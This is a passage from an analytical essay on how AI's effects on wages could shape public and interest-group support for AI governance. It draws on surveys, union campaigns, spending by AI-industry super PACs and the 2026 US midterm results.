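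A stock transfer could attract people who oppose ordinary redistribution. A well-paid analyst who expects AI to raise her salary has a reason to vote against higher income taxes. But she would pay nothing directly if AI companies had to give up shares, unless she owned shares in them. So Lall's findings about redistribution in general don't necessarily apply to policies aimed at AI companies.

### Why the results differ

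Many political economists treat support for redistribution as a kind of insurance: people want more of it when they are more likely to need it. But AI can raise both a worker's pay and the risk of losing the job, and these push in opposite directions. Suppose a scheme takes 5 percent of everyone's wages and pays $30,000 a year to people who lose their jobs. A purely self-interested worker would compare what they expect to receive with what they expect to pay:

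expected gain = r × $30,000 − (1 − r) × 5% × pay

Here r is the worker's own estimate of the chance of losing their job. With invented numbers:

| What the worker expects | Pay | Chance of losing job | Expected gain from the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect from AI | $60,000 | 10% | $300 |
| AI raises pay | $72,000 | 10% | −$240 |
| AI threatens the job | $60,000 | 20% | $3,600 |
| Both | $72,000 | 20% | $3,120 |

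A worker who expects AI only to raise their wage should oppose the scheme, as Lall's theory predicts, while a worker who expects AI only to threaten their job should support it, even if both have the same job. But the raise affects support much less than the threat does. Even at the higher wage, the worker gains from the scheme once they put their risk of losing the job at just under 11 percent. In this example, self-interest can make exposed workers oppose redistribution only if they think AI adds almost no risk to their own jobs.

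That belief may be changing. In the British experiment, only about a tenth of people thought they were likely to lose their jobs to someone with better technological skills. ChatGPT was still new in mid-2023, and University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* notes that people may feel more at risk as companies use AI more widely. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average American worker now sees a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The two studies asked different questions in different countries, so they can't establish a trend.

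The insurance model can't fully reconcile Lall's findings with those of Haslberger and colleagues. People who had just used ChatGPT became more supportive of social policy, while people in exposed occupations were less supportive of redistribution, even though both groups tended to expect benefits from AI. They may have had different policies in mind. The clearest effect in the British experiment was on support for training, which someone can favour while opposing higher benefits. Half an hour with ChatGPT is very different from years in an exposed occupation. People in exposed jobs are also often well paid, and may have disliked redistribution before AI, although Lall's experiment is meant to help with that problem.

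Studies that compare occupations also disagree. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* covers 26 European countries and finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are more likely to support the radical right, the reverse of Lall's result. It measures exposure by comparing patents with the tasks in each occupation, and most of its survey data predate ChatGPT. The AI it measures may therefore be more like older automation, which mainly replaced people.

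Even for current AI, *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) finds that forecasts of which occupations are vulnerable differ widely, and suggests this may be why public opinion is unsettled. *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* measures both exposure to AI and complementarity, or how far AI helps people with their work instead of taking it over, to try to separate exposed workers who benefit from those who lose out. It finds that both affect demand for redistribution and support for right-wing populists.

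Some, but not all, of the disagreement comes from comparing different policies and different kinds of exposure. None of these experiments measured what people wanted the government to do after being told that AI was narrowing or widening wage gaps. We can only infer how voters would react to such news from how they respond to threats, messages and their own use of AI.

A planned experiment could fill part of this gap. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a study of 1,500 people. Participants would watch a video about technology that replaces workers, one about technology that makes workers more productive, or an unrelated one. Half of all participants would later learn that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, shares and data centres, and that wealthier households own most of these assets. The study would separately measure support for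 redistribution, AI regulation and taxes on capital. The registry lists no results yet.

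## What each outcome would mean for support of AI governance

No study has traced the effect of a change in wage gaps on votes or laws, so the table below is inference. It assumes that people back policies that protect their own income, an assumption that surveys only partly support.

| Outcome | Who gains | What they would probably back | Who loses | What they would probably back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
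| Professionals lose their pay premium | Lower-paid workers who move up, and customers | Freedom to use AI at work, looser licensing | Established professionals | Licences and limits on AI in their own field |
| Top experts pull away | A few leading experts and their firms | Freedom to run AI with little human checking | Ordinary professionals and beginners | Required human review, training, higher taxes on top pay |
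| Wages converge but capital gains most | Owners of AI companies and other capital | Low taxes on capital, light national rules | People who live on wages | Taxes on capital, public funds, limits on concentration |

### If professionals lose their premium

If AI lets paralegals and nurse practitioners do much of the work of lawyers and doctors, the losers would be well paid and already organised in professional associations, while the winners would be scattered. Suppose a rule that only lawyers may use AI to write wills is worth $10,000 a year to each of 5,000 lawyers and costs each of a million customers $60. Customers lose $60 million and lawyers gain $50 million, but only the lawyers have much reason to campaign. They may not even need a new law if a licensing board can apply its existing rules to people who use AI.

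Teachers, a licensed profession, have already turned against some uses of AI. In 2025 their union, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), wanted a "seat at the table" with the companies building AI for schools, according to Sparks (2026). On 27 May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, called for restrictions on AI tools for students. By 1 December, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026), she was also calling for an immediate pause on AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, until independently verified safeguards exist, and for a ban on AI that improves itself.

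Limits on AI tools for students could protect children, teachers' jobs or both. The pause is a safety rule whatever its supporters' motives, because it would cover the most dangerous systems whether or not they can teach. One way to judge such demands is to ask whether they would still make AI less dangerous if nobody's job were at stake. A ban on nurse practitioners using AI for diagnosis, even when they are as accurate as physicians, would fail that test.

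Many union demands fall in between. In August 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that California unions were backing a bill to stop employers from relying mainly on AI to fire or discipline people. In September 2026, they were pressing the governor to approve workplace rules, according to CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026). Human review of firings protects all employees, not just incumbents, but it doesn't address the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon.

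The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, describes its California agenda as "AI safety measures". The label may win unions support because safety rules are popular, but a politician could then pass a bill on workplace surveillance and claim to have delivered AI safety.

Unions have helped safety advocates more directly by opposing federal laws that would override state AI laws. The AFL-CIO, the AFT and the Writers Guild of America West signed a letter to Congress alongside safety groups such as Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The letter is mostly about workers' rights, but a state that keeps its power to regulate AI can also require safety tests.

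Workers who gain from AI may resist limits on it, as construction unions already do. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that spending on data centre construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026, while other private non-residential construction was shrinking. An electricians' union in Northern Virginia took on hundreds of apprentices. Construction unions have fought proposed state and national pauses on data centre building, and their national coalition announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. The president of an office workers' union replied in September that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. With its members divided, the AFL-CIO's leadership has been reluctant to join the opposition.

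Electricians are an imperfect guide to how a better-paid paralegal would behave, because they gain from building data centres, not from AI that makes their own work easier. They have mainly resisted limits on construction, the source of their gains. By the same logic, a paralegal whose pay depends on AI would fight a ban on AI-written contracts but would have little reason to oppose testing whether models can help with weapons, unless the tests kept her best tools off the market. She might also never connect her raise with the absence of a rule, which would make people like her hard to organise.

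### If top experts pull away

In this outcome, the losers include people who never get a first professional job, and they have no employer or union in common. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who also worried about what AI would do to the careers they were just beginning. Some feared they would spend years learning skills and go into debt for jobs that AI would then eliminate. Mamo said politicians did not yet have a robust answer. He suggested training and rules on layoffs caused by AI, but acknowledged that it is hard to tell when someone has lost a job to automation.

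Which policies people prefer may depend on how they see AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred help with retraining.

Required human review could appeal to both safety advocates and ordinary professionals. A law that made experts check everything their AI agents do would create work for other qualified people. It would also cut the best experts' pay, from $200 a day to $115 in the earlier worked example. This would give ordinary professionals a reason to support the law and star experts and their firms a reason to oppose it. The law would make AI safer only if the reviewers caught mistakes, but many of the BCG consultants accepted GPT-4's wrong answer.

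Workers who lose out might also want higher taxes on top salaries. Governments already tax salaries, so nobody would have to prove that AI caused a particular lawyer's raise. But the few people who would pay more would be rich and well connected, and ordinary professionals who hope to become stars might side with them.

### If wages converge but capital gains most

In this outcome, almost everyone who lives on wages falls behind owners, though some of these workers also own shares through their pensions. In September 2026, Weingarten asked the Treasury Secretary to investigate the AI industry's debts because of the danger to her members' retirement savings, according to AFT (2026). Teachers could lose as employees because of AI, and could also lose retirement savings if the AI industry crashes.

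A surgeon whose salary doubles owes income tax on the raise, but American investors whose shares double usually owe nothing on the gain until they sell. Voters who want a share of those gains would therefore need another policy, such as a tax on unusually high profits or a public fund that owns part of the AI companies.

A public fund could also change what voters think of safety rules. If it owned half of a group of AI companies worth $5 trillion, on behalf of 250 million adults, each adult's share would be worth $10,000. A safety rule that lowered the companies' value by 10 percent would cost each adult $1,000 on paper. Avoiding a disaster might be worth that much, but opponents of the rule could tell every voter what it cost them.

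Limits on concentration, such as blocking mergers or making a leading company share access to its models, could spread profits across more firms. They could also complicate safety oversight, since inspectors can watch five developers more easily than fifty. Kate Gage, who runs a non-profit, describes a related split among the industry's critics in *The AI Factions* (2026). One group wants binding rules because advanced AI could be catastrophic, while another thinks the main problem is who controls it. Anger about profits would probably strengthen the second group more.

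Owners of AI companies have the money to oppose regulation. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* argues that the concentration of capital in AI has increased the technology sector's interest in regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. The organisations behind the letter to Congress, which oppose the AI industry, say that the industry, its investors and its lobbyists spent hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 pressing for a law against state regulation. They also say the effort failed several times.

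The industry is also divided on safety. In the 2026 elections, much of its money went through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage reports that the Leading the Future network and its allies, which want light national rules, spent $27.9 million. Leading the Future's funders include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in one of their networks, Public First, and teachers' unions helped fund another group. These figures exclude lobbying.

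AI companies would probably be more united against redistribution, because a law that takes half of every company's stock hurts all of their owners, while a testing requirement may hurt a careful company less than its rivals. This is also an inference, and some owners may accept a milder version, as Altman's old proposal for a gradual transfer of shares suggests.

### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, were an early test of this reasoning. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, AI was a newly prominent issue, and candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. But many factors seem to have driven the results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the publication Transformer, concluded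 that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

Polls gave very different impressions of how much AI mattered. These figures come from Gage, Mills, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*:

| Poll | What it measured | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, before the election | AI or data centres as most important issue for own vote | under 0.5% |
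| Reuters/Ipsos, before the election | AI as most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| NBC News, before the election | AI data centres as most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI as what drove the vote | 1% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centres as a crucial or major factor | 56% |

The four low numbers come from questions about the single most important issue, whereas voters in the exit poll could call several issues major. Someone angry about electricity prices could name the cost of living as the top issue and still count data centres as a major factor. Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, so they could want tougher rules even if AI wasn't the reason for their vote.

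Campaign results are weak evidence about AI, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two groups hostile to the industry targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost, but most were Republicans. Public First offers a better comparison because it backed candidates from both parties. Of the Public First candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. If support for AI safety had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better.

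Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 AI "boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then, but this shows little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than other Democrats, though this may be because their opponents had also turned against data centres. Still, The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

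Results were clearer when people voted directly on data centres. The side against development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Newsweek's audience that Democrats and Republicans differed little in places voting for restrictions.

In line with the table of scenarios, construction unions defended the work they gained from AI, and investors spent money to keep rules light. But the most visible opposition came from local residents, often over electricity bills, rather than from professionals protecting their pay. Wage gaps themselves were hardly an issue. The closest example was a Democratic attack on Republicans for backing tax breaks for data centre developers, which fits the outcome in which owners gain most. That message also drew on anger about corruption and prices, so it doesn't show that voters were thinking about capital's share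 of income.

The elections may still change policy. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and WilmerHale's count of 55 Democratic seats would leave the party five short. The president would also have to sign the bill. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide over what to do because very different kinds of Democrats won.

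### Support for safety rules may depend more on danger than on pay

Wages may matter less to support for AI governance than these scenarios imply. People could want safety rules because they think AI is dangerous, whatever it does to their pay. If so, the wage outcome would have little effect on whether governments regulate AI, but it would affect which policies governments add to safety rules, such as licences, training or taxes on capital.

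Safety rules are already popular across the pay scale and in both American parties, though no one yet knows whether AI will narrow or widen wage gaps. Many people also say they would accept an economic cost. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. A survey in March 2025 gave similar results. Neither survey asked about voters' own pay, though, and losing a national lead is less immediate for voters than losing a raise.

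Support could also fall somewhat and still be a majority. Published safety tests are favoured by 89 percent of Americans. If higher wages turned a quarter of those supporters against the idea, about two thirds of the public would still favour it.

Wages could matter more to support for AI governance when politicians combine policies. In Verasight's poll, 81 percent supported a government power to block risky models and 69 percent supported a public stock fund, so between 50 and 69 percent could have supported both. Among Republicans, at most 48 percent could have supported both when the question about the fund named Senator Sanders. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that Sanders also introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. If anger about profits leads politicians to put safety rules and a stock fund into one law,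 the safety rules could get fewer votes than they would alone.

Wages could also affect how hard people push for AI governance. Most Americans agree with safety rules, but few vote because of them. Hashim and colleagues report that Brad Carson, who leads Public First, has argued that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small fraction of the electorate. People who have lost a career to AI might become intense voters more readily than people who have only general worries about AI.

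Pay may also affect how dangerous people think AI is. In the British experiment, using ChatGPT made people more hopeful of benefiting from AI and less worried about its dangers. The experiment lasted minutes and changed nobody's wage. But if years of higher pay had a similar effect, workers who gained from AI might stop supporting safety rules because they no longer saw the danger.
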